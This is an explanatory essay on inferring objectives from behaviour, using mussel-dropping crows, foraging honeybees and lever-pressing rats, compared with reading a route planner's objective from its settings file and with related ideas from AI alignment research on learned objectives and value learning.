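# Inferring the objectives of humans and animals from behaviour, compared with reading an AI system's goals from its code

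## Three meanings of "objective" and three kinds of access

Inferring objectives from behaviour means working out what a person, an animal or a machine is trying to achieve by watching what it does. Biologists do it when they ask what a foraging animal maximises, and economists do it when they estimate preferences from purchases. Computer scientists do it with inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates from recorded actions the scoring rule that would make those actions sensible. An objective, in the broad sense, is whatever an observer takes a system's behaviour to maximise or bring about. A software system's objective seems easier to find, since a programmer often has to write it down and anyone with the code can read it.

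OSRM, an open-source route planner, gives every road a weight, normally its length divided by a "rate", and prefers routes with low weight. It finds the shortest route if all roads have the same rate, and the fastest if each road's rate equals its speed. For cars, a settings file called the *Car profile* determines which weight is used. One active line selects "routability", meaning travel time with a bias towards certain roads, and two inactive lines offer plain duration and plain distance. An engineer who wants the program to minimise travel time switches to the duration line and rebuilds the road data.

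Carrion crows on the Eden Estuary in Scotland fly up with mussels and drop them on hard ground to break them. To write the corresponding line for a crow, somebody would have to know what the bird is minimising. *Strategies of mussel dropping by Carrion Crows Corvus c. corone* (Whiteley, Pritchard and Slater, 1990) considers one candidate, the total height the bird has to climb. If a mussel dropped from height h breaks with probability p(h), and the chance is the same on every drop, as the researchers' own tests from one metre suggested, the crow needs 1/p(h) drops on average and climbs a total of h/p(h) metres. Low drops take little climbing each, but the bird needs many of them, while very high drops take more climbing than is needed to break the shell. The researchers dropped mussels from a ladder at five heights between one and eight metres, and found that the total climb was least at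 about 2.5 metres over concrete and about 5 metres over a tray of mud and shells. Over the real mussel bed, the crows dropped mussels from 4.3 metres on average. Zach had come to a similar view of Northwestern crows in *Selection and Dropping of Whelks By Northwestern Crows* (1977), where he reported that they dropped whelks from 5.23 metres and needed 4.36 drops to break one.

So "minimise total climb" is a fair but incomplete first draft of the line. The Scottish crows dropped mussels from 2.2 metres when at least five other birds were within eight metres, and from 4.6 metres when they were alone. Crows steal one another's shells, and a mussel that falls further lies unguarded for longer. We also can't tell from the measurements whether a crow keeps anything like a count of metres in its head. Gamble (2000), in *Suboptimal Foraging Behavior by Herring Gulls*, points out that natural selection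 may favour simple rules of behaviour that happen to match a theorist's prediction, without any awareness by the bird.

### Fitness, sweetness and sugar

The word "objective" has three meanings. A training objective is the score by which a learning process selects behaviour, such as the points a game-playing program earns while it learns. Reproductive fitness plays a comparable part in evolution. A represented goal is encoded inside the system and guides its choice of actions. A behavioural objective is the objective whose pursuit best describes what the system does, whether or not anything inside the system encodes it.

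Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) make nearly the same distinctions for machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, using the terms base objective, mesa-objective and behavioral objective. Their mesa-objective is narrower than a represented goal, because a trained system has one only if the system itself searches through options and ranks them by an explicit criterion.

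The human taste for sugar shows how the meanings of "objective" can differ. For most of human history, sweetness reliably indicated energy-rich food such as fruit and honey, and according to the review *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis* (2025), people who liked it had a survival advantage. Newborn babies like it without being taught. Evolutionary fitness corresponds to the training objective here, but hardly anyone who eats a biscuit is thinking about fitness, and the habit can now harm health. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (2025), a twin study, lists tooth decay, type-2 diabetes and obesity among the reasons governments try to reduce sugar intake.

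Someone who eats a biscuit may be seeking sweetness or sugar, and the behaviour fits both descriptions because the biscuit provides both. Experiments on mice have separated the two. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* (2022) recounts that mice without sweet receptors still develop a strong preference for sugar, because a circuit running from the gut to the brain detects sugar after the animal has swallowed it. Artificial sweeteners act on the same tongue receptors as sugar but do not activate that circuit, and they create no such preference. "Seeks sweetness" therefore cannot describe the mice without sweet receptors, though it would fit an ordinary mouse offered only sugar. It is less clear whether people work the same way. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* (2026) calls the human evidence limited and warns against assuming that no sweetener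 engages gut–brain pathways.

Which goal the mouse or the person represents, if any, is a separate question. A newborn that sucks at a sweet taste may be showing a reflex rather than pursuing a goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes two criteria for a represented goal, which are that it controls rational behaviour and that it combines with other goals and new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps starts to stretch. By these criteria, a runner who wants energy for a race, and puts a drink back after reading on the label that it contains only sweetener, is acting on a represented goal of getting calories. A bottle cap, at the other extreme, represents no goal. It keeps water in the bottle because a designer chose a shape that does so. Hubinger and colleagues observe that its behavioural objective may be just to behave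 like a bottle cap, which is an accurate description but not a useful one.

Some philosophers deny that a represented goal is anything more than a behavioural objective. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a popular position, narrow dispositionalism, on which desiring something is being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Representationalists also require the right internal structure. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions both views. A tennis player may be trying to win, or to win by a certain margin, and neither watching the player nor examining the mechanism settles how finely to describe the goal. The paper concludes that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. That conclusion is strongest when rival descriptions predict the same behaviour, because when their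 predictions differ, as with the mice, one description predicts the behaviour better on any view of what goals are.

### Reward, beliefs and planner

Computer scientists describe behaviour in a handful of terms, and the crow can illustrate all of them. A *state* is the situation at a given moment: where the bird is, what it holds, what lies beneath it, who is near. An *action* is something it can do in that state, such as climb another metre, let go or give up. A *policy* is the rule that fixes which action the system takes, or with what probability, in each state. A *reward function* gives a number to each state, action or transition, say minus one for every metre of climb and plus thirty for an open mussel. *Beliefs* are what the system takes the state to be. They can be wrong, because an agent has only its observations to go on; *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind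 Reasoning* (2025) gives the formal version. The *planner* is the process, with all its errors and biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. In one line:

policy = planner(reward function, beliefs)

An observer sees samples of the left-hand side and wants to infer one of the terms on the right. The Scottish crows show why this is difficult. According to the ladder tests, the drop height that requires the least total climbing over a mussel bed is about 5 metres, but the birds used 4.3. Perhaps their reward function also counts lost shells, which is roughly what Whiteley and colleagues suspected, since 6.8% of the sequences they watched ended with the mussel lost. Perhaps only the climb matters and the crows' planner is imprecise. Or perhaps the crows overestimate how hard the mussel bed is. All three explanations fit the 4.3 metres. The birds dropped mussels from much lower heights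 in company, which favours the first explanation, but only if we already assume that crows respond sensibly to the risk of theft.

A normative assumption is such an assumption about an agent's values or errors, one that observing the agent cannot supply. No amount of observation removes the need for one. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, notes in *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* that even complete knowledge of a policy does not determine the reward function or the degree of rationality behind it.

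### From black box to labelled parts

Seeing a system's workings might help an observer infer its objectives, depending on whether the workings are labelled. In 2020 Armstrong distinguished three levels of access. With *black-box access*, an observer can watch or test what a system does but cannot see its workings; with complete black-box access, the observer can put the system into any environment. With *white-box access*, the observer can follow the workings step by step but has no labels showing what each part is for, as in a program whose names have all been replaced with random strings. *Structured white-box access* adds the correct labels, such as "belief" and "preference".

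The route planner illustrates all three kinds of access. A driver who requests routes and compares them with a map has black-box access, and may guess that the program favours fast roads. An engineer who has the code without its names or comments can see that every road carries a number and that the program chooses routes with low totals, but cannot tell whether the numbers stand for minutes, metres or money. The engineer can learn that only from the word "duration" and the comment beside it. The readable line at the start of the comparison therefore belongs to the highest of the three levels, and it is informative only as far as its label is correct.

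Whiteley and colleagues had much less to work with. They watched crows on the shore during one late winter but did not run experiments on them. They estimated, rather than measured, the height of drops on a nearby runway at two to three metres.

Full access to one level does not determine the next. Many different mechanisms produce the same behaviour, if only because a programmer can always add parts that do nothing, and several labellings can fit one mechanism. Armstrong thinks that a preference for simple mechanisms deals well with the first problem but not with the choice of labels.

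He remarks that people have a mixture of black-box and structured white-box access to one another. They watch what others do and label it using their theory of mind, the model they already have of how minds work. When a speaker freezes on stage, for example, the audience takes it for fear. This works because human beings resemble one another. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong adds that people also apply their theory of mind to the wind, the stars and the stock market, where it misleads them. He infers that it is a product of human evolution and can't be assumed to hold for minds in general.

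A commenter on the essay objected that no special faculty is necessary. Someone who has seen ten typical doorknobs labelled as such can form the concept of a doorknob, and an alien given ten labelled examples of human motivation could likewise form a concept of it, with fuzzy edges. Armstrong answered that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are interpretations that people put on agents. The two positions are closer than they sound. The commenter has a good case for the everyday concept, but concedes that it would not yield an exact reward function. However, the labels for human motives come from people who are already using their theory of mind, and nobody has comparable labels for crows.

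### Goal inference as planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the everyday skill into a model that they could test. Planning runs from a goal to actions, and their model runs it backwards. A walker in a maze pays a cost of 1 for each straight step and √2 for each diagonal one until it reaches its goal. It tends to take the cheaper way but sometimes errs, and a parameter β sets how reliably it chooses well. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

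P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

A goal is more probable if a walker with that goal would have been likely to take the observed steps, and if the goal was likely to begin with. The model assumes that the walker's planning is approximately rational and that its beliefs match the real layout of the maze. With planning and beliefs fixed, the observer can compute how probable each goal is.

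Sixteen people watched dots move through mazes towards objects marked A, B and C. The experimenters introduced the dots as intelligent aliens and paused them at various points so that people could rate how likely each object was to be the dot's goal. Some mazes had a gap in the central wall. When a dot went round the wall even though the gap was a shorter way to B, people rated B as less likely, well before the dot had turned towards any of the objects. They were reasoning about what the dot would have done if it had wanted B.

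The paper opens with a woman in the street who stops, turns and runs the other way. In a model with a single fixed goal, her turn can only be noise. A second model allows her goal to change, and a third allows her to finish an errand first. Across all the mazes, the changing-goal model correlated best with people's ratings, at 0.97, against 0.93 for the errand model and 0.82 for the fixed-goal model. A crude heuristic, that the goal is probably whatever the walker last moved towards, reached 0.96. It failed in a small group of trials where the latest steps were ambiguous and only the earlier path distinguished the goals, so the case for inverse planning over the heuristic rests largely on those trials.

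These correlations measure agreement between the model and the participants. The experimenters drew the dots' paths, so the dots had no goals of their own. The result is therefore good evidence that people interpret others as approximately rational planners, but it doesn't show how often those interpretations are right.

Later work relaxes the assumptions. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers an agent's goal and beliefs together. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) reviews models of planners with limited foresight or biased attention, and addresses how to choose environments in which behaviour reveals the most about such limits. Each relaxation reintroduces an unknown that the observer must determine with better data or another assumption.

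### Four questions for every case

Four questions apply to every claim about an objective, whether it concerns a honeybee, a taxi driver or a language model:

- What data did the observers have?
- What did they assume about the agent's beliefs, abilities and errors?
- Which rival objectives would fit the data as well?
- What available check could have shown the inference to be wrong?

For the crows, the data are the heights of about 350 drops by unmarked birds. The inference assumes that upward flight is the effort that matters to the crows and that they can tell one surface from another. Rival explanations include saving time and reducing the risk of theft. The ladder tests checked the inference, because they could have shown that the height requiring the least total upward flight was one metre or eight, far from the height the crows used.

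However, researchers do not always reject a proposed objective when it fails a check. Barash, Donovan and Myrick, writing in the 1970s, cited reports that herring gulls drop shellfish on sand as readily as on rock. Gamble studied gulls that dropped clams on grass beside a suitable road, and others that dropped a clam and caught it again in mid-air. She attributed the drops on grass to passing cars and the catching to play, and kept the premise that evolution has shaped the birds to forage efficiently.

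## What honeybees maximise when they forage

Gamble's premise that evolution has shaped gulls to forage efficiently does not specify what an efficient forager maximises. It might be food per hour or food per unit of effort, and maximising each can require different behaviour. Behavioural ecologists call the quantity they assume an animal maximises a *currency*. For bees collecting nectar, they have mainly debated two currencies, both based on energy.

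A currency stands in for reproductive fitness. West, Dall and colleagues, in *Behavioural Ecology in the 21st Century*, think biologists have an advantage over those who model human choices and have to guess what people are trying to maximise, because natural selection produces organisms that behave as if they were maximising fitness. But nobody can measure how much one trip to a flower bed adds to a bee colony's fitness, so modellers still have to guess what to measure in its place. *Optimality Explanations* points out that they usually substitute something easier to measure, such as average energy intake.

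### Decision, currency, constraints, prediction

To build an optimality model, a researcher first picks a decision, such as how many flowers a bee visits before it flies home. The currency is the quantity used to rank the possible decisions. The constraints describe what the animal can do and what doing it requires, such as how far away the flowers are, how much energy flight uses, and how much nectar fits into the crop, the pouch in which a bee carries it. The model predicts the decision that yields the most currency within those constraints. If real bees do something else, the researcher may have chosen the wrong currency or got a constraint wrong, and can't tell which from the mismatch alone. Most such models also assume that selection has been strong enough to bring the population to the predicted behaviour despite chance and other influences.

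Suppose that a bee gains energy E on a trip, spends energy C and takes time T. The two currencies are:

net rate: N = (E − C)/T

efficiency: Q = E/C

They can disagree, as they do for these two trips:

| | E | C | T | Net rate N | Efficiency Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip A | 10 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Trip B | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1.67 | 6 |

Which trip is better depends on what the bee is short of. In 12 units of time, it can make trip A three times for a net gain of 24, or trip B four times for a net gain of 20. But if the bee wears out after spending 12 units of energy, it can make trip A six times for a net gain of 48, or trip B twelve times for a net gain of 60. The twelve B trips take 50% longer in total than the six A trips, but this matters only if time is scarce.

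### Why bees leave with room in their crops

Honeybees often fly home with partly filled crops from flowers that still have plenty of nectar. If a bee were only collecting energy from flowers as fast as possible, it would have reason to leave early only where nectar was running low. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, asked whether the weight of the nectar could explain the early departures, since a bee carrying more nectar uses more energy on each further flight.

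The experimenters trained twelve marked bees to visit three artificial flowers 30 metres from the hive. Each flower held one microlitre of sugar solution and was refilled after every visit, so a bee could go round the flowers for as long as it liked. A sliding cover controlled how long the bee had to fly before it could land on the next flower. The average flight ranged from about 4 seconds for one bee to about 50 for another, to imitate flowers growing closer together or farther apart. A bee's crop was full after roughly 55 visits.

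In their model, every flower adds the same amount of energy, so the gain rises in proportion to the number of visits. The cost rises faster. The bee carries one drop after the first flower, two after the second and so on, and over n visits the extra cost of carrying nectar between flowers is proportional to

1 + 2 + ... + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2

With 20 seconds between flowers, the model predicts that a bee maximising net rate will make 55 visits and a bee maximising efficiency only 19. (Schmid-Hempel and colleagues define efficiency as (E − C)/C, which equals Q − 1 and so ranks the options in the same order as Q.) According to their equations and average figures, a bee that leaves after 19 visits delivers about 200 milliwatts to the hive, compared with 245 for a bee that leaves after 55. But its net gain is nearly 10 joules for each joule it uses, compared with about 8.7.

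The bees behaved much more like efficiency maximisers than net-rate maximisers. When the researchers made a separate prediction for each bee from its own flight and handling times, the net-rate predictions differed significantly from the observed numbers of visits (t = 8.54, P < 0.001), while the efficiency predictions did not (t = 0.43). But the number of visits varied less from bee to bee than the efficiency model predicted, and the model fitted less well when flights between flowers were long.

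The metabolic rates came from earlier studies, not from these twelve bees, so Schmid-Hempel and colleagues doubled and halved them to see whether the conclusion would change. Efficiency still fit better than net rate. The most awkward choice was whether to count the time a bee spends unloading nectar in the hive. Leaving out that time moved the net-rate predictions closer to the observations, but efficiency still fit significantly better.

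The proposed explanation for why selection would favour efficiency in a worker bee is that she can do only a limited amount of flying in her lifetime. Earlier research had found that a bee's flight metabolism deteriorates as she uses up this capacity, until she can no longer forage. Each joule she used in flight would then permanently reduce the foraging she had left, so she would bring more nectar to the hive over her lifetime if she collected more per joule. The bee that wears out after 12 units of energy in the two-trip example has this kind of limit.

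Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel (1986), in *Central-place foraging in honey bees*, acknowledged that they had found this rationale after seeing the result. They thought it would be more convincing if the model also predicted behaviour in circumstances it had not been designed for. They used measurements by Núñez, who had varied the flow of nectar and placed the food between 100 and 2,000 metres from the hive. His bees filled their crops more when the flow was greater and when the journey was longer.

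Both currencies predict those trends. To separate them, Kacelnik and colleagues varied the assumed energy used to carry nectar over a wide range and looked for the values at which each currency matched the measured loads. They called this a variant of "inverse optimality", because it works backwards from behaviour to an unknown quantity in the model. Efficiency matched at a plausible value, while net rate matched only if carrying nectar used more energy than is consistent with physiological measurements. However, the efficiency model also predicted that bees would fill their crops at every distance when nectar flowed fast, and at 600 metres or less they did not.

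Núñez had instead attributed the partial loads to the exchange of information at the hive. A bee that stays away for a long time misses other workers' news of better flowers, so she may benefit from returning early. Kacelnik and colleagues found this plausible but left it out because they wanted to show that energy alone could predict the loads accurately. Their success shows that the exchange of information isn't needed to explain the loads, though it may also matter to the colony.

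A more damaging challenge concerns the energy needed to carry nectar. *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* reports that bees with the same weight in their crops had higher metabolic rates when the food source rewarded them faster. It proposes a motivational drive as the cause, and concludes that the efficiency hypothesis loses support because the weight carried does not determine how much energy foraging uses. If carrying nectar took no extra energy, a bee at flowers that never ran dry would do best to fill her crop on either currency, and the 1985 model could no longer explain why she leaves before it is full. But Higginson and Gilbert (2004) cite other research in which crop load does affect energy use, and they report that later models of foraging bees have usually assumed efficiency while also treating the rate of gain as important.

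### Four bumblebee studies that fit both currencies

Bumblebees had seemed different from honeybees. Several studies from around 1980 concluded that they maximise net rate, and a standard textbook, Stephens and Krebs's *Foraging Theory*, cited four of these as examples. Charlton and Houston (2010), in *What Currency Do Bumble Bees Maximize?*, took the four studies at face value, replaced net rate with efficiency in the original models, and recalculated the predictions.

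Hodges studied when a bumblebee should give up on a plant. If the first flower holds very little nectar, the other flowers on that plant are probably poor too. Hodges calculated that a bee maximising net rate should leave if the first flower held less than 0.25 microlitres. The threshold for a bee maximising efficiency is 0.19 microlitres. He then offered bees first flowers with 0, 0.5 or 1.5 microlitres and found, as predicted, that more of them stayed when the flower held 0.5 or more. But any threshold between 0 and 0.5 predicts the same result. A first flower with 0.22 microlitres would have distinguished the two currencies, since an efficiency maximiser should stay and a net-rate maximiser should leave.

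Best and Bierzychudek watched bumblebees on foxgloves, whose flowers hold less nectar higher up the stem. Their net-rate model predicted that a bee would leave after the fourth flower, and the efficiency version predicts the fifth. On average the bees left after flower 4.55. This result does not distinguish between the models, because reasonable changes in the assumed values give predictions from 4 to 5 for net rate and from 4 to 6 for efficiency.

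The remaining two studies were Pyke's. In one, he compared neighbouring patches of different flowers. If bees move to whichever patch gives the higher return, the returns should become equal, whichever of the two currencies the bees maximise. In 1977 the patches differed by 0.02 in net rate and 0.04 in efficiency, and in 1978 by 0.17 and 0.48. The larger efficiency gap in 1978 is not clear evidence against efficiency, because the two measures are in different units and Charlton and Houston could not test from Pyke's published figures whether the gap was significant.

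Pyke's other study compared rules for moving between the flowers on a single stem, such as always going to the nearest flower not yet visited. Even a perfect measurement of the rule bees follow could not have shown whether they maximise net rate of energy gain or efficiency, because they spent energy at the same rate, 0.010, under every rule. Net rate is the rate of gain minus 0.010, and efficiency is the rate of gain divided by 0.010, so both put the rules in the same order. Four of the rules also tied with the bees' actual movements, at a net rate of 0.107 and an efficiency of 11.7.

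Charlton and Houston found that the four studies of bumblebees support efficiency as well as they support net rate, so it was a mistake to cite them as evidence for one over the other. They do not conclude that bumblebees maximise efficiency. The original researchers were not comparing the two currencies, so they had no reason to choose conditions in which the two predict different behaviour. Reward functions have the same kind of ambiguity in a more formal sense, because different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

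More exact measurements would help only if the researcher also knew the bees' metabolic rates accurately. Charlton and Houston therefore recommend changing the energy content of the food and seeing whether behaviour changes. In general, this should affect the choices of a net-rate maximiser but not those of an efficiency maximiser. Suppose the nectar on the two trips becomes a quarter as rich, while the costs and times stay the same. Trip A then yields 2.5 units and trip B yields 1.5. Their net rates fall to 0.125 and 0.167, so a net-rate maximiser that used to prefer trip A should switch to trip B. It should make this switch once the nectar drops below a third of its original energy. Efficiency falls to a quarter of its old value for both trips, to 1.25 for A and 1.5 for B, so an efficiency maximiser should still prefer trip B.

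### Fast and slow food

In each model so far, the bee has one fixed currency. In *Honeybee economics*, Stabentheiner and Kovac (2016) studied whether bees change what they economise on when the food supply changes. The choice they examined was how warm a bee keeps its body. Honeybees produce heat with their flight muscles throughout a foraging trip. This uses a great deal of energy, but a warmer bee can suck up sugar solution faster.

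Twenty-two marked bees made 504 visits to an artificial flower inside a small chamber. For some visits the sugar solution was unlimited, and for others it arrived at 15 microlitres a minute. The researchers calculated each bee's energy use from the carbon dioxide it gave off, weighed the bee before and after to find its gain, and measured its temperature with an infrared camera.

With unlimited food in the shade, the bees kept producing about 60 milliwatts of heat even as the air warmed to 29 °C, although less heat would have kept their body temperature constant. Their thorax temperature rose from about 37 °C to around 40 °C, and they drank faster. When food came slowly and extra warmth could not speed up drinking, the bees stayed roughly as warm as they needed to be to take off, and produced less heat as the air warmed. Stabentheiner and Kovac conclude that bees maximise their intake rate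 when they can and save energy when the food source limits that rate, with a gradual transition between the two.

This is good evidence that bees adjust their energy use to the food they will gain, but weaker evidence that they maximise exactly one currency or the other, because the study tests only the direction of the adjustments and does not predict how warm a bee should be under each currency. The study also failed to confirm the explanation for partly filled crops. When food flowed slowly, efficiency did not depend on how much the bee had drunk, and when food was unlimited, efficiency rose with the volume drunk. However, these figures cover only the stay at a single feeder and leave out the flights between flowers and back to the hive, which is when a heavy load uses extra energy in the 1985 model.

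The findings could be reconciled if bees maximise something broader, such as their total net energy gain over a day. Earlier theorists had proposed this, but Stabentheiner and Kovac note that it had remained unclear whether bees achieved it by saving time or by saving energy. A bee with that objective could look like a net-rate maximiser on one day and an efficiency maximiser on another. The experiment that Charlton and Houston recommend would need care, because richer sugar solution is also thicker and slower to drink, and bees may heat themselves more to compensate. An experimenter who changes the energy in the food can therefore change C and T as well as E.

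### Replacing one currency with another

The list of candidates now includes net rate, efficiency and daily gain, and a sceptic may wonder whether any observation could stop it growing. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin raised the general form of this worry in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979). They criticised biologists who divide an organism into separate traits and invent an adaptive story for each. When one story fails, these biologists replace it with another, and when a trait looks less than optimal, they explain the shortfall as a trade-off with some other adaptation. They never consider that the trait might not be an adaptation at all.

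Pierce and Ollason (1987) applied the objection to foraging theory. They argued that nobody can test whether animals are optimal, or whether selection shaped a behaviour for a specific function, and that no evidence had supported any optimisation model of foraging.

The evolutionary biologists Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith replied in 1990 that biologists use optimisation models to test ideas about the constraints on evolution and to understand adaptations better, not to show that natural selection produces optimal solutions. On this view, the assumption that bees are well adapted is a tool for asking what they maximise, and a researcher who rejects net rate as the answer has learned something about bees. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* similarly argues that only someone who claims that selection was the only important influence on a trait needs the strong adaptationist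 view, and that population biologists often use the models for more modest purposes.

The honeybee research supports part of each position. Gould and Lewontin could have used it as an example of their criticism. When net rate failed to predict the bees' behaviour, researchers replaced it with efficiency and later explained the change by bees' limited flight budgets. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues also mentioned more complex currencies, which they could have tried if efficiency had failed too. The research never tested the premise that bees maximise something useful to the colony.

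But their choice of replacement was constrained. Efficiency had to predict particular numbers of visits, and then match Núñez's bees using a physiologically plausible figure for the energy spent carrying a load. It could have failed either test, as net rate did. Pierce and Ollason's claim that no foraging model had been supported is therefore too strong, unless "supported" means proved. Kacelnik and colleagues themselves wrote that rejecting one model is clear progress, that failing to reject another does not prove it right, and that they could not yet claim their interpretation was the only one.

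The flight-budget argument can also be tested without the crop loads that inspired it, because it predicts that bees that work harder will wear out sooner. The earlier finding that flight metabolism deteriorates with use supports this prediction. However, Charlton and Houston point out that making the best use of a fixed energy budget maximises the energy a worker brings home in her lifetime, but not necessarily the rate at which the colony produces new workers, which is closer to fitness.

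West and colleagues argue that behavioural ecology differs from storytelling because it states competing hypotheses mathematically. They give the example of female fig wasps, which adjust the proportion of sons and daughters they produce to the number of other females laying eggs in the same fruit, but come less close to the optimum in situations that their species rarely meets. These errors count as evidence because the rarity of a situation predicts where they will occur, whereas simply calling an animal imperfect could excuse any result. Bees may likewise fall short of the optimum at three artificial flowers that refill within seconds, an unusual situation for them, which is one reason Núñez's more natural distances were a useful second test.

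### What the bee itself keeps track of

Even if efficiency described every honeybee's crop load exactly, it would be a behavioural objective and, like the crows' total climb, not necessarily a represented goal. The dance a returning forager uses to recruit other workers offers a hint about what she registers. Kacelnik and colleagues cite Waddington's finding that the dance reflects both the rate at which a source delivers food and the energy the bee spends, with the energy spent having the larger effect. That fits a ratio of energy gained to energy spent better than a simple difference between them. It also suggests that something in the bee responds to effort as well as to food, though the dance is itself behaviour that has to be interpreted.

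A simpler mechanism might be enough to make a bee stop drinking. *Crop Load Links Gustatory and Feeding Responses to Foraging Specialization* compares pollen, nectar and water foragers at the beginning and end of their visits. Bees with fuller crops responded less strongly to sugar and drank less. The study reports an association and does not compare currencies. But if filling the crop does reduce a bee's motivation to feed, losing interest at a certain fullness could be one of the simple rules Gamble had in mind.

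## Whether a rat presses a lever for the food

A bee that lost interest in foraging at a certain fullness would fly home at a sensible moment without any goal of saving energy. A rat that presses a lever for food pellets may likewise lack the goal its behaviour suggests, but experimenters can test whether it does. The rat may press because it wants a pellet and knows that pressing produces one, which psychologists call *goal-directed action*. Or the lever may trigger the pressing automatically because pressing has so often produced pellets before, whether or not the rat still wants them. Psychologists call this a *habit*. The behavioural objective "get pellets" fits both rats, but only the goal-directed rat has a represented goal of getting them. While the pellets keep coming and the rats stay hungry, both press, so an observer can't tell them apart by counting presses.

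### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson introduced the standard test, *outcome devaluation*, in 1981. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that changing the food's value should directly change how much a rat presses only if the rat knows that pressing produces the food and can judge the food by the rat's current needs.

The experimenters first train a hungry rat to press a lever for food. In *Stimulus control of habits*, for example, rats received 40 sucrose pellets in one session regardless of what they did, then earned a pellet with every press until they had collected 20 from each of two levers. Next, they make the food unattractive while the rat has no access to the lever. They may let it eat pellets until it is full, or give it pellets together with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. A control group gets the pellets and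 the drug on separate days, so it is ill just as often but has no reason to associate the pellets with illness. Finally, the rat returns to the lever, and the experimenters count its presses without delivering any food.

If pellets arrived during the test, each press would bring the rat something that now disgusts it, which could directly suppress pressing even in a rat that pressed purely from habit. Without pellets, the rat can learn nothing new about the consequences of pressing. It has never felt ill after a press, so it has a reason to hold back only if it combines two things it learned separately: that the lever produces pellets and that pellets make it sick.

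*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, a study of drugs and habits, shows the difference. When no food arrived, rats pressed as much for devalued pellets as for good ones. They did check the food tray less often, which means that the nausea had spoiled the pellets for them and that they were not pressing because they still liked the food. When the pellets returned, devalued rats in the saline group pressed less than their controls. A test with food would have classed these rats as goal-directed. (Rats that had received eticlopride, a drug that blocks a dopamine receptor, kept pressing even then.)

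### How much practice makes a habit

After moderate training, rats press less for a devalued food, but after extensive training they keep pressing. De Wit and colleagues credit Dickinson's group with first demonstrating this change, in work that includes Adams's 1982 experiments. The usual explanation is that repetition strengthens a direct link from the stimulus to the response until the link controls the behaviour. According to *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?*, the change is a matter of degree, and pressing has both a goal-directed and a habitual component early in training as well as late.

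The amount of practice is not the only influence on whether a rat presses for the food. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Thrailkill and colleagues trained rats for 4, 22 or 66 sessions to press only while a tone was sounding. All three groups pressed less once the pellets had become associated with illness, so even 66 sessions had not produced a habit that was independent of the food's value. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, by contrast, a lever slid into the box at the start of each trial, and rats that were sensitive to devaluation of the food after one session lost that sensitivity within six.

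Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of ten or eleven rats for 2, 8 or 16 days. Only the rats trained for 8 days pressed less for the devalued food. The usual account, that long repetition forms a habit, fits the 16-day group, but the 2-day group had hardly had time to form one. Those rats may not yet have learned which food the lever produced. Pressing less after devaluation is therefore good evidence of a goal, but a rat that keeps pressing may have a habit or may not know which food the lever produces.

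### Attempts to produce habits in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported the same shift in people. Participants pressed keys for two snacks over one day or three, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack more than the one-day group did. The experiment had only 31 participants, and for years it was the only one to show that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation.

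De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce such a shift. The last two experiments in the table are attempts to repeat Tricomi's.

| Task | Participants | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | The experimenters disconnected one wrist from the shock machine |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | The experimenters removed one earpiece |
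| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | A "stock market crash" made some coins cost points |
| Press a key for M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | 1 or 3 days | Participants ate their fill of one snack |
| Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | 1 or 3 days | Participants ate their fill of one snack |

All five attempts failed. In the shock experiment, responses fell by 74% for the wrist that was now safe and by 2% for the other, and the length of training did not significantly change that gap (p = 0.19). The noise experiment came closest to an effect (p = 0.062), but the people with the most training adjusted no worse than those with the least. In the Fritos experiment, the three-day group pressed an average of 8,642 times in training, compared with 1,897 for the one-day group, but was just as sensitive to devaluation.

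These samples were larger than Tricomi's, so the studies are unlikely to have missed an effect as big as the one she reported. But people may well form habits outside the laboratory that these tests don't detect. Someone who has just watched an experimenter remove an earpiece can easily tell that the noise can't reach that ear. De Wit and colleagues suspect that explicit changes like this encourage people to think about what they are doing.

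Later experiments have had mixed results. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* trained people outside the laboratory with a phone game, and longer training did make them less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had more practice and more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses after a single session of about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one experiment and about 30% in another. They have not yet shown that their task measures the same thing as other habit tests, or that it reflects habits in daily life.

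Another way to test for a habit is to change what the response produces. In *contingency degradation*, responding starts to prevent the reward instead of earning it, and a person acting from habit should be slow to stop. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that this test was no better at detecting habits in people (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

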